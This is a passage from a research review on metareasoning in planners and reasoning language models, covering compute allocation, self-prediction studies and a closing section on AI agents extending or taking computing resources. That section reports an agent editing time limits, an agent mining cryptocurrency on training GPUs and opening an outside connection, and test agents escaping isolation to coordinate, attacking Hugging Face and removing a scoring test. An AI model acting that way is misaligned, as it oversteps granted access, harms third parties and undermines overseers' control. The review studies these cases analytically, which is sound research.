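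An even division is a weak baseline, though, and the scenario is hypothetical. The more serious limitation, which Callaway and colleagues point out, is that the method assumes the program has an exact model of its own computations. The program had one in the tests because the simulated results followed the same probabilities it used to predict them. A working planner would have to learn those probabilities, and its errors would affect every term in the formula.

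### Worlds that don't wait

In the board games, the position stayed the same while the programs computed. Lin and colleagues tested planners in four windy worlds, each a 100-by-100 grid, where an agent had to reach the upper right corner. At every step, the agent could either follow its current plan or think for one cycle, and either choice carried a penalty.

For each action, the planner keeps an upper bound on the cost of reaching the goal, and further computation lowers these bounds. The metalevel assumes that the next cycle of computation will lower each bound by no more than the last one did. Suppose the best action has a bound of 100 and another has 104, and the last cycle lowered them by 2 and 10. If the next cycle lowers both by the same fraction of those amounts, the second action's bound falls below the first's when the fraction is above one half. If all fractions from 0 to 1 are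 equally likely, the expected saving from being able to switch to the second action is 1, so another cycle is worthwhile if it costs less than 1.

To measure how much thinking could help in each world, Lin and colleagues introduced the "metareasoning gap", the expected cost of following the initial rough plan divided by the expected cost under the best possible metareasoning. A gap of 1 means thinking can't help. Since they couldn't compute the best possible metareasoning, they substituted the expected cost for an agent that already knows the best plan, which gives an upper limit on the gap. In one version of the first world, the average cost was 1,089 for the rough plan and 103.9 for the best plan, so the gap was at most 10.5.

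The experiments compared the metareasoner with planners that computed either for a fixed number of cycles at the start or with a fixed probability at each step, and ran each one 1,000 times per setting. In the first world, the metareasoner beat even the best-tuned of these planners at every combination of costs. In the second, computing and acting both cost about ten times as much in the starting cell as elsewhere. The metareasoner computed only briefly there and did the rest in other cells, while the planner that computed only at the start did very badly.

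The third world was much harder. The agent drifted while it planned, and the wind over most of the grid blew away from the goal. Planning for one to three cycles and then leaving was close to optimal. The metareasoner did well on many runs, but sometimes it drifted into a cell it had never visited, where it had no record of earlier improvements. It then had to plan again, and it drifted further.

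In the fourth world, an extra wind along the top edge gave a lost agent a way back, and the metareasoner did much better, even though the gap at the start was smaller (at most 1.8, compared with 3.8 in the third world). So the potential benefit of thinking at the start is an imperfect guide to how well a metareasoner will do. The large gaps in the first two worlds also come from the design, since Lin and colleagues arranged the winds to make the initial plan extremely poor. When they tried looking several cycles ahead instead of one, errors accumulated and performance got worse.

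### Searching while moving

Many planners can keep searching while they carry out the first steps of a plan. In *Metareasoning for Concurrent Planning and Execution*, O'Ceallaigh and Ruml added two decisions to such a search. Their planner pauses to search before its next move when it expects the pause to save more time than it takes. It can also commit to only part of its current path, so that it can reconsider at a doubtful junction. They measured the total time from the request until the agent reached the goal, which the table gives in units of one move for four hand-made maps.

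| Map | A* (plans fully, then moves) | Real-time search without these decisions | With pauses | With both decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested dead ends | 166 | 5,322 | 970 | 241 |
| One long wall | 102 | 717 | 101 | 140 |
| Many small obstacles | 29,578 | 2,997 | 2,997 | 2,997 |
| Winding path with a way round | 177 | 638 | 161 | 161 |

A* was slow on the map with many small obstacles because it had to compare a huge number of almost equally good routes before moving. The new planner correctly determined that pausing was useless on that map, but it paused often on the deceptive one.

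On larger tests, including a sliding-tile puzzle and two video games, the planner that makes both decisions matched or beat the leading real-time methods. A* was still hard to beat at finding paths on a map from a commercial game, where straight-line estimates of distance are quite accurate. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml found that the bell curves their planner uses to predict its future estimates fit the data remarkably badly, and they were surprised that the planner worked so well. They limited the search by counting positions instead of seconds, so the limit didn't include the metalevel's running time.

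A program can also benefit from metareasoning that it doesn't do itself. Tuisov shows that multiplying A*'s heuristic by a constant, as the anytime search does, follows from the value of computation under a simple model of the heuristic's errors. Some of the fixed rules used as baselines may therefore already include part of what the metalevel would compute, which would reduce the metalevel's measured advantage.

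### Robots and games in real time

*Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) considers a robot with a deadline and several outline plans. For example, a cook who needs a pot could take the nearest one, under a stack of dishes, or walk to one that stands free. Each outline lists steps such as picking up the pot, and a motion planner has to turn every step into exact movements. Nobody knows in advance how long the motion planning will take or how long the movements will last. The metalevel uses distributions learned from earlier problems to choose which outline gets each unit of planning time.

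Finding the best allocation is NP-hard, as it is for plans that expire, so the program DP_Rerun makes a simplified calculation and repeats it at every time step. It met the deadline in 48 per cent of 100 runs in a simulated office building, and in 53 per cent when moving objects to a kitchen worktop. A greedy rule, which always worked on the outline with the shortest average time, succeeded in 43 and 48 per cent, and taking turns among the outlines never succeeded. Each figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so these runs don't establish that DP_Rerun is better than the greedy rule. The difference was clearer in two smaller tests where some outlines could take too long or never work. DP_Rerun succeeded about twice as often as the greedy rule in these tests, although taking turns did as well as DP_Rerun in one of them.

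Sung and colleagues didn't count the scheduler's own computing time against the deadline in their main comparison, which matters for the tree search over possible schedules because it is slow. The tree search did best on all five small tests, but on the two robot tasks it succeeded in only 25 and 15 per cent of runs, even after computing for an average of 21 and 45 seconds. DP_Rerun needed about 10 to 20 millionths of a second on the small tests, which is fast enough for a robot to use.

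Two projects from 2026 train a small neural network to set the time limit for an ordinary planner. In one of them, *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026), the planner is a tree search like those used for Go. In Pac-Man, Snake and a real-time version of Tetris, the network sets the search to run for one to four frames. While the search runs, a fast set of reflexes supplies the moves, and the search starts from the position where those moves are expected to lead. In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same while the player thinks, but the player's clock runs down.

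The network did better than every fixed time limit in all five games, and it still worked without retraining when Muppidi and colleagues ran the game and the player on two separate processors. In the three video games, every option gave the search the same average of 32 simulations per frame, so the improvement there must have come from when the planner searched rather than from more computation overall.

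*Learning Robot Metareasoning* (Magnino, Marino and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to robots. The robot commits to a number of steps and carries them out without correcting its course while the planner works on what comes next. A longer commitment gives the planner more time but makes the robot slower to react if an obstacle moves. In 300 simulated navigation runs, the best fixed commitment was five steps for reaching the goal and one step for total reward. The learned policy beat both on both measures.

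Neither project has to put a price on thinking, because delay already lowers the score through its effects in the world.

### What the planners could change

These programs contain different facts about their own computing, and a few of them can influence how much time they will have later.

| Planner | What it represents about its computing | How its choices affect later computing time |
|---|---|---|
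| Othello program | How much unexamined positions usually vary; a time penalty | No effect |
| Go program | A limit on how much more simulations could help; a price per simulation | Stopping early saves simulations for later moves |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | The probability of each result; the cost | No effect beyond using up its budget |
| Agent in the windy grid | How much the last cycle improved each estimate | No effect on its speed, but thinking can move the agent |
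| Real-time search | The usual error in its estimates; how fast its search advances | Committing to a longer path can allow a longer search |
| Robot with outline plans | Time spent on each outline; the likely time remaining | No effect beyond using up the time before the deadline |
| Player of real-time games | The search program's features and estimate of the position; in Hex and Go, the time on its clock | In Hex and Go, a quick move saves time for later |
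| Robot that commits to steps | Its last time limit; statistics on how the last search went | A longer commitment gives the planner more time |

The Go program comes closest to placing a value on future computing resources. Hay and colleagues interpret its threshold as the value of one more simulation at a later move. The program saves a simulation for later if running it now is worth less than the threshold. But the designers set the threshold by calibration, and the program can't derive why a saved simulation is useful.

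O’Ceallaigh and Ruml acknowledge that a shorter commitment in their real-time search leaves less time for the next search, and that their planner has no satisfactory way to account for this. The 2026 robot can learn about this effect from experience during training. It learns that longer commitments are better in some situations, and it doesn't need a representation of a processor to do so.

All these choices either move thinking time from one decision to another or gain more of it by reacting more slowly. They don't make the processor faster or prevent anyone from switching it off.

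The experiments are good evidence about efficiency because they hold much of the setup fixed. Russell gave both Othello programs the same evaluation function, and Muppidi and colleagues left the search program unchanged while they trained the network that controlled it. But the tests don't show whether a planner would buy a faster processor if it could, because none of the planners has that option.

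To tell the two kinds of planner apart, an experimenter would have to add an action like the parcel planner's button and vary its price. A planner that calculates the benefit of pressing should stop once the price exceeds it, while one that presses out of habit would probably carry on.

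## Experiments with neural networks that decide how long to think

Most of the search programs in these tests estimate what a computation is worth before running it. A neural network can learn to stop at a sensible time without making this estimate.

Many recent experiments use language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token takes roughly the same computation, so the length of the chain shows how long the model has thought. After each token, the model either continues its working or begins the answer, which is the metalevel choice between computing and stopping.

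The model learns how long to think through training, not from a programmed rule. It attempts the same question several times, and a separate program scores each attempt for correctness and sometimes for length, then adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The comparison between the benefit of thinking and the computation it uses therefore happens outside the model, as it did for the mail sorter, and only after the model has finished thinking.

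### Paying for useful reasoning

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based such a score on Russell and Wefald's value of computation. The reward for a chain of thought is

reward = log P(right answer, with the chain) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × number of tokens

P is the probability that the model itself gives to the right answer, and γ is the price of a token.

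Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of answering a question correctly without any working, and each token lowers the reward by 0.001. A chain of 100 tokens that raises the chance to 80 per cent has a reward of 1.39 − 0.10 = 1.29. A chain of 300 tokens that raises it to 90 per cent has a reward of only 1.20, so training favours the shorter one. If the model already has a 90 per cent chance, even a chain that makes it certain of the right answer has a reward of only 0.105 before the deduction for tokens, so any chain longer than 105 tokens has a negative reward.

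This formula differs from the original value of computation in two ways. First, because of the logarithm, raising the chance of a right answer from 1 to 4 per cent gets the same reward as raising it from 20 to 80, although the second improvement produces 20 times as many extra right answers. Second, the formula uses the right answer, which a planner doesn't have while it is thinking, so the model has to learn to judge from the question alone whether long reasoning is worthwhile.

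De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four chains for each training question, discarded those that scored below the average for that question, and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this five times on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. They compared this method with STaR, an older method that keeps any chain leading to a right answer, however long it is. The models had 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which is small for language models.

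| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled, %) | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 34.8 | 262 |
| 3 billion | STaR | 47.4 | 223 |
| 3 billion | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1 | 171 |
| 8 billion | Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 56.4 | 254 |
| 8 billion | STaR | 61.9 | 215 |
| 8 billion | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5 | 146 |

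The new reward saved 23 to 32 per cent of the tokens compared with STaR, without lowering accuracy. To check whether the models were simply thinking less about everything, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions that the untrained model could answer without working from those it couldn't. With the new reward, the smaller model's chains of reasoning were 50 per cent shorter on the easy questions than on the hard ones, compared with 34 per cent under STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36 per cent under both methods. So the reward made the smaller model more selective, but mostly just made the larger one briefer. On a separate test with subjects from outside the training data, the larger model scored 36.4 per cent with the new reward and 40.2 per cent with STaR. The difference is within the margin of error, but it could still be a real loss.

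### Choosing among three modes

A model can also commit to an amount of thinking at the start. *Learning When to Think* describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters whose first token is one of three words: NoThink for a quick answer, Short for brief reasoning, or Long. During training, an answer counts as wrong if it takes more than 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode. A right answer receives the following rewards, depending on its length.

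| Tokens used | NoThink | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

NoThink therefore gives the highest reward for answers of up to about 800 tokens, and Short for answers of up to about 3,000. The main difficulty is that a mode with a slight advantage gets picked more often, receives more of the reward, and soon displaces the others. To prevent this, the designers forced the model to try every mode early in training and added a small correction in favour of the less-used modes.

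An earlier version with two modes failed on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Within 30 to 50 training steps, the model was using the same mode every time. Correct answers took only about 300 tokens, and when the model couldn't solve a puzzle, more tokens didn't help. Further computation therefore had about zero value on every puzzle, so there was no difference between puzzles for the model to learn.

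Competition mathematics varies much more in difficulty, and there the model kept using all three modes. By the end of training it chose NoThink about 20 per cent of the time, Short 32 per cent and Long 47 per cent. It used NoThink mostly for the easiest of five difficulty levels and Long for the hardest, although it had not been shown the levels. On 500 test problems, its mean length was 2,811 tokens, 41 per cent below the original model's 4,796, and its accuracy was 0.782 against 0.796. Models that had learned only one of the modes needed 27 per cent more tokens to reach the same accuracy, so choosing between modes helped. The saving over the original model was 76 per cent on easier school problems and 12 per cent on a hard competition. These are averages over three training runs of one small model, and the designers had to set the limits to suit the task.

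### A price that comes from a budget

In both of these projects, the designer chose how heavily to penalize computation. Many users instead have a limit on total computation. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to maximize average accuracy under a limit on average computation. The model answers each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, and the most common answer becomes its final answer.

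The solution puts a single price λ on every answer and picks, for each question, the number of answers with the highest value of

accuracy − λ × number of answers

Suppose λ is 0.05, so three additional answers are worthwhile only if they raise accuracy by more than 0.15. If they would raise it from 0.95 to 0.96 on an easy question, from 0.55 to 0.80 on a harder one, and not at all on a hopeless one, only the harder question should get them. Zhai and colleagues prove that total use never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the λ that just uses up the budget. Unlike the constant c of Hay and colleagues, λ depends on the other questions, and it rises if more of them would benefit from extra answers.

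Calculating the exact allocation requires knowing how accurate the model would be at each setting, which means running it many times. Zhai and colleagues did this once, then trained a small classifier to imitate the result from 16 easily computed features, such as a question's length and whether it contains fractions. They did not train the language model itself. With an average budget of three answers, the classifier's allocation achieved an accuracy of 0.575 on competition problems, compared with 0.534 for a random allocation and 0.586 for the exact one. An equal allocation of two answers each achieved only 0.517, but this is a weak baseline because a vote between two answers can't settle a disagreement.

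In tests on only 200 questions from each of two collections, the classifier agreed with the exact allocation more than 91 per cent of the time. This suggests that fairly superficial features of a question are often enough to predict whether more computation will help.

### When several questions share a budget

*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven reasoning models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam gave the questions' point values and set one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam, and the models had to decide for themselves how to divide the tokens among the questions. They could work in any order, skip questions and return to them later. Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each length and reused the same questions with different orders and point values, so that they could tell which of these affected the models' behaviour.

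They estimated how much effort a model spent on each question by splitting its working wherever it named a question. The first three rows of the table are correlations, averaged over all seven models. A value of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relationship, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
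| Effort and difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Questions seriously attempted (five open models) | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Score compared with an equal split of the budget | +2.6 | −0.4 | −5.0 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and ran out of tokens before the end. They spent more effort on harder questions, but this difference shrank as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign that a model keeps working on a difficult question once it has started, without having decided beforehand that the question is worth the time.

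They also ran each model on every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to measure how many tokens a solution needed. This let them rank the questions by points per token. In ten-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the questions the models worked on overlapped 59 per cent with the best-ranked ones, the same as by chance, and 76 per cent with the earliest ones. On average, a model used 32 per cent of its tokens on questions it had failed even with the large separate budget. The two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest questions came first and were worth the fewest points than when the order was reversed.

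Asking the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions. On the longest exams, the open models seriously attempted 54 per cent of the questions instead of 40. But they still followed the order of the exam, and point values still had almost no influence. The comparison with an equal split is slightly unfair to the models, because under the equal split they saw each question alone, without others to distract them. The seven models were also all open or relatively cheap, so the results may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

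The models in Fan and colleagues' exams could adjust as they went. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested planning alone, on 20 models in 30 configurations. Each model was given up to about 30 problems and a budget of half the tokens it had earlier used to attempt them all. It had to list the problems it would try, in order, and say how many tokens it would spend on each. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta then used the recorded results to work out what the plan would have achieved, and scored it on a scale where a random order gets 0 and the best possible plan gets 1.

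When the token allocations were only advice, the average score was 0.10. When they were binding, so that a problem counted as solved only if its allocation covered the recorded length, the average was −0.60. The second score makes the result look worse than it is, because the random order used as a baseline didn't have to state any allocations. Even so, the allocations were poor. Replacing them with equal shares, for the same problems in the same order, recovered 57 per cent of the difference between the two scores. Giving each problem its true length plus a fifth recovered 89 per cent. In a further test on problems the models had already solved, the score with binding allocations was still negative in 66 of 71 groups, so the choice of impossible problems doesn't fully explain the failure.

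These results are compatible with the savings from learned thinking modes. When a model trains on one question at a time, every token carries the same penalty, and the model only has to recognise hard questions. In an exam, using a token on one question means giving up whatever it could have gained on another, so the model has to compare questions it hasn't started. This resembles the newspaper company's problem of dividing computing time among cities, and a model that has learned good habits for single questions won't necessarily be good at it. The results of Zhai and colleagues suggest that much of the necessary information is easy to obtain, so training on whole exams might help. Fan and colleagues mention one such attempt, ROI-Reasoning, which trains models to solve or skip questions under a shared limit but keeps the order of the questions fixed.

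### A forecast at every token

A language model can also explicitly model its own computation. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP-RC, a method that makes a model predict its chance of success and the remaining length of its response while it writes.

To choose each token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, including spare ones that never appear in text. ZIP-RC converts the spare tokens' scores into a grid of probabilities, one for each combination of final quality and remaining length. The model already calculates these scores when it chooses the next token, so it does no extra computing for the forecast.

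The training data came from about 100,000 attempts at mathematics problems, with each model attempting each problem twice. At every point in an attempt, the correct cell is the one that matches the number of tokens that actually remained and a trained checker's estimate of the quality of the answer that followed. A penalty during training keeps the model's ordinary writing unchanged.

A separate sampling program uses these forecasts to manage several attempts at the same problem. It repeatedly decides which attempts to continue, which to drop and whether to start more, and it chooses the set with the highest value of

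expected quality of the best attempt − β × [α × total tokens + (1 − α) × tokens in the longest attempt]

β sets the penalty on computation, and α sets the relative weight of total computation and waiting time. This is a value of computation in the original sense, calculated while the model runs. It is also less short-sighted than the one-step policy, because it evaluates each attempt up to a planned cut-off rather than only one token ahead.

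The program forecasts quality and length together so that it can choose a good cut-off. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem finish after 2,000 tokens and are right 80 per cent of the time, while the other half take 10,000 tokens and are right 20 per cent of the time. An attempt that runs to the end has a 50 per cent chance of success and takes 6,000 tokens on average. Two attempts with a cut-off at 2,000 tokens take 4,000 tokens in total and have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer. The program couldn't calculate the benefit of the cut-off from separate forecasts of a 50 per cent chance of success and an average length of 6,000 tokens.

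Manvi and colleagues tested three small models. On the 2024 edition of a hard mathematics competition, one of them scored 65.8 per cent with ZIP-RC and 53.1 per cent with ordinary majority voting, using about the same amount of computation. On a mix of tests with mostly easier problems, the gap was smaller, at 92.2 against 91.0 per cent. The score depended heavily on how the program used its forecasts of each attempt's quality. When it dropped every attempt with a low forecast, the score on the hard competition fell to 43.3 per cent.

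The forecasts were rough. At the start of an attempt, they put 45 to 48 per cent of the probability in the wrong cells, judging by 256 actual attempts at each problem, although some of that error comes from the limited number of attempts. At the end of an attempt, the models classified their own answers as right or wrong with 82 to 88 per cent accuracy.

This system has perhaps the most detailed computation model of those described so far, but the model that makes the forecast doesn't act on it. The sampling program blocks the spare tokens, so the forecast never enters the text and the model's written reasoning can't refer to it.

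### Predicting oneself and being predicted

A model may be able to predict its own success just by judging how hard a problem is, without any self-knowledge. A teacher can often predict which exam questions a pupil will fail in the same way. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* therefore proposes a stricter standard for introspection.

According to *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), a model has access to its own internal state only if it can report on that state better than another model with the same outside information. In one of the paper's experiments, a model writes a sentence and then judges whether its own "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. A second model judges the first model's temperature from the same instruction and sentence. If the second model does equally well, the first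 model's performance shows only that it can recognise odd sentences.

Felix Binder and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2024. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in their study, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it. It adds that later researchers attributed this to similarity, because models are good at predicting any model that resembles them and each model resembles itself most. The original result is also in some doubt, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) lists the study among those that found no privileged access.

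*Would this change your answer?* repeated the comparison with two models of about 8 billion parameters. Each model learned from examples of its own behaviour to predict how it would respond if part of a request changed, and also learned to predict the other model's responses. Training made the predictions much more accurate, but the models predicted their own responses no better than each other's.

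*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) reached a similar result without this training. Models predicted how often they would show various behaviours in tests. When they had only a general description of a test, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour. This rose to 0.19 when they read their own past results and to 0.24 when they read the exact questions. An outside model that read the same past results reached 0.28. The outside model may just have been a better forecaster, but the models also predicted themselves no better from their own records than they predicted another model from that model's records.

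*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested how much a model's explanations of its answers helped a separate model predict what the first would do in other cases. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. However, those other models always came from a different family. A closely related model might have explained the answers just as well, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage comes from self-knowledge or from similarity between models.

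The predictions most relevant to metareasoning, whether a task will succeed and how much computation it will take, tend to be too optimistic. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most could predict better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), one model that had just finished a set of tasks estimated its success rate at 77 per cent, when it was 22 per cent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents, language models that write and run software by themselves, underestimated how many tokens a task would take.

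Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of their probability of success, and that bad decisions came from inaccurate estimates. After seeing themselves fail, some models became less overconfident and made much better decisions, but others didn't.

### Telling an agent what it has left

An agent can be told its remaining budget instead of having to estimate it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a small module that adds a note to the agent's instructions at every round, stating how many times the agent has used each tool and how many uses remain. At the start, the module also recommends how to use the tools when the budget is ample or nearly gone. This information is meant to let the agent adapt without further training.

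The note shows how much budget the agent has left, but not how much the task still needs. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five leading agents could estimate the latter. At each step, an agent had to give upper and lower limits for the budget it would still use, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. The agents that were best at the tasks weren't reliably the best at forecasting, and the correlation between the two abilities was only about 0.35. Training could improve the forecasts.

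If training can improve a model's forecasts of its own computation, it might also teach the model other things about itself, such as what hardware it runs on or what would cause someone to stop it. Testing for this would give direct evidence on whether a system's model of its own computation tends to develop into a broader model of itself. None of these studies tests this, and perhaps nobody has.

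A first attempt could use the pairs of models that De Sabbata and colleagues trained in similar ways, except that the reward for one model in each pair took the length of its output into account. An experimenter could ask both models about their wider situation and compare their answers with those of an outside model that had the same information. If the model rewarded partly on length did no better than its partner, that would count against the idea, at least for small models and this kind of training. Such a null result is fairly likely, because in *Would this change your answer?* training improved the models' predictions without giving them any advantage in predicting themselves.

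### The network that walked in circles

The Sokoban network that walks in circles is older and much smaller than these language models, but it is the clearest case of a network that learned to give itself more time to think. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push may make a level impossible. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play the game and found it solved more levels if they made it wait a few steps before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and studied how it walks in circles without touching a box.

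The network does a fixed amount of computation at each step and carries the results over to the next, so it can compute more before an irreversible push only by taking steps that change nothing. It loses 0.1 points per step and earns 10 for finishing a level. A loop of four steps is worth taking if it raises the chance of finishing by more than about four percentage points.

Taufeeque and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the circles serve this purpose:

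- Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, when mistakes do the most harm.
- When they forced the network to wait for six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early circles disappeared.
- When they stopped the network just before a circle and made it wait for the same number of steps instead, it afterwards followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels.
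- When they trained new versions that could stand still at a lower price than moving, those versions stood still more often, and the total time spent on circling and waiting hardly changed.

The last test resembles the experiment with a button and a varying penalty, except that each penalty had its own training run. It therefore shows that training responds to the penalty, but not that a finished network would respond if the penalty changed afterwards. The second test does give evidence about the finished network, because a network that circled purely out of habit would have kept circling after the wait, and this one mostly started on the task right away.

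These behavioural tests can show what makes a network seek more computation, but not what the network represents. To study that, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes, which are simple formulas, fitted to recorded examples, that each read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. One probe read the direction in which the network would push each box, and it was right more than 90 per cent of the time even 50 steps ahead. They used this probe to track the plan as it developed. The probe's accuracy score was 51 per cent at the start of a circle, against 68 per cent at comparable moments in other games, and it rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 otherwise. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly found that the plan improved in every layer of such a network during forced waiting.

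A probe can also find information that the network doesn't use, so an intervention is needed to show that the information affects behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the network's internal activity so that the probe gave a different reading, then checked whether the behaviour changed to match. It did so 49 per cent of the time for the directions of the boxes but only 7 per cent of the time for the player's own direction, although the probe for the player's direction also predicted the future quite well.

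Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares the values of rival plans, but they have low confidence in this, since the network may do so in a form their probes couldn't read. Because the network circles when its plan is poor and mostly stops circling after a wait, it must register in some way that the plan isn't ready, which would be a very crude computation model.

The network has about 1.3 million parameters and observes only a grid of walls, boxes, targets and a player. Nothing in the game represents the computer that runs the network. It still learned to give up points for computing time, because training rewarded the versions that did. A network can therefore learn to seek computation without an explicit self-model when the means of getting it comes up thousands of times in training. But this network learned only to gain time by walking, and it has had no chance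 to learn about processors or the people who could switch it off.

Language models have been trained on text about both. The same combination of probes and interventions could test whether they connect this knowledge with their own operation. ZIP-RC already provides a readable forecast of how much more computation a model needs. An experimenter could look for the internal activity behind that forecast, change it so that the model predicts a much longer task, and see whether the model becomes more likely to request a larger budget.

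## Cases of AI agents extending or taking computing resources

Unlike the parcel planner, agents built on language models can run commands on the computers they use, and some commands change how long a program may run or which machines it runs on. A few developers have reported agents that used such commands in ways nobody had authorised. To seek computing power for its own thinking, an agent would also need a model that connects the command with its later performance. The best evidence of such a model would be that the agent sought the computation for its task and mentioned its own limits in its written reasoning. The evidence would be weaker if the agent might simply have been trying to clear an error message or raise a score.

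### Raising a time limit

In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system that uses language models to do machine-learning research. It proposes an idea, edits code to test it, runs the experiment and writes a paper. The "Bloopers" section of Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist* describes a run in which the experiments hit the time limit. The system tried to edit the code to allow more time instead of making it faster.

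A longer time limit might have helped the system finish its task. But the extra computing time would have gone to the experiment, not to the language model that wrote the code. A planner that seeks computation, by contrast, gives itself more time to search.

Sakana AI published examples of the edited code, which show what the system changed but not why. The system's job included editing the experiment file, and the published edit appears to concern timing instructions in that file. In the code Sakana AI released, the limit that actually stops an experiment is in a separate program that the system can't edit. The version used in the reported run may have been different, but the system may never have changed its own limits. Programmers often respond to a timeout error by raising the time limit, and a model trained on their code could do the same without representing anything about its own computing.

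*Danger AI Scientist Danger* quotes two more incidents from Sakana AI's paper. In one, the experiment file kept relaunching itself until a person intervened. In the other, the system saved a copy of its progress at every step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. Neither seems to have helped the research, so both were probably programming mistakes.

### Processors that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent developed by researchers connected with the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.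 The team concluded that the agent had used the graphics processors provided for its training to mine coins. In another episode, it had opened a connection to an outside address, which could have let someone control a server remotely.

The agent wasn't told to do any of this and didn't need to for its tasks. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, but doesn't identify a goal that it served. Nor does the team report any attempt to spend the coins. An agent that mined coins to buy something later would be a striking example of instrumental convergence, because money is useful for almost any goal. Mining took processor time away from the training that was improving the agent, so a planner that valued processors for its own thinking would have had a reason not to mine.

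The team says its logs record the agent starting the commands that led to the suspicious traffic. Their account includes neither those commands nor any of the agent's reasoning, so readers can't check whether the agent set out to mine cryptocurrency or ran software that happened to mine it. The agent could clearly redirect processors, but there is no evidence that it saw a link between processors and its own performance.

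### Agents that kept track of their budgets

The best-documented case began in early July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared software store. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

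Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research.

Each agent had a limited budget, and many of them wrote about how much they had left. About ten hours after one agent set up the main message board, a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget introduced itself. The first agent passed on its notes, reasoning that the newcomer could take over the research. Other agents recruited agents that had nearly exhausted their budgets to run experiments that might end their runs. Dividing work by remaining budget is a rough form of deliberation scheduling, but the models that Fan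 and colleagues tested with exams showed little sign of doing anything similar.

Some agents also weighed benefits against risks. One considered submitting its answer with a test of the scoring system still in place. It estimated that the test had an under 5 per cent chance of helping and perhaps a more than 20 per cent chance of spoiling the agent's result, so it removed the test.

These agents had a computation model expressed in words. But in the episodes that Wijk and colleagues describe, they treated their budgets as fixed, and handed over work or volunteered for risky experiments before the budgets ran out.

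### Protecting a run and giving it up

The machines the agents worked on sometimes reset, which also returned an agent's memory to an earlier state. Some agents seem to have saved notes on the message board so that the notes would survive a reset, and one built an automatic log of resets. An agent that saves notes for this reason must represent that an event in a machine will affect what the agent can use later. None of the search programs in the earlier experiments could represent this, so saving the notes is some evidence of a self-model.

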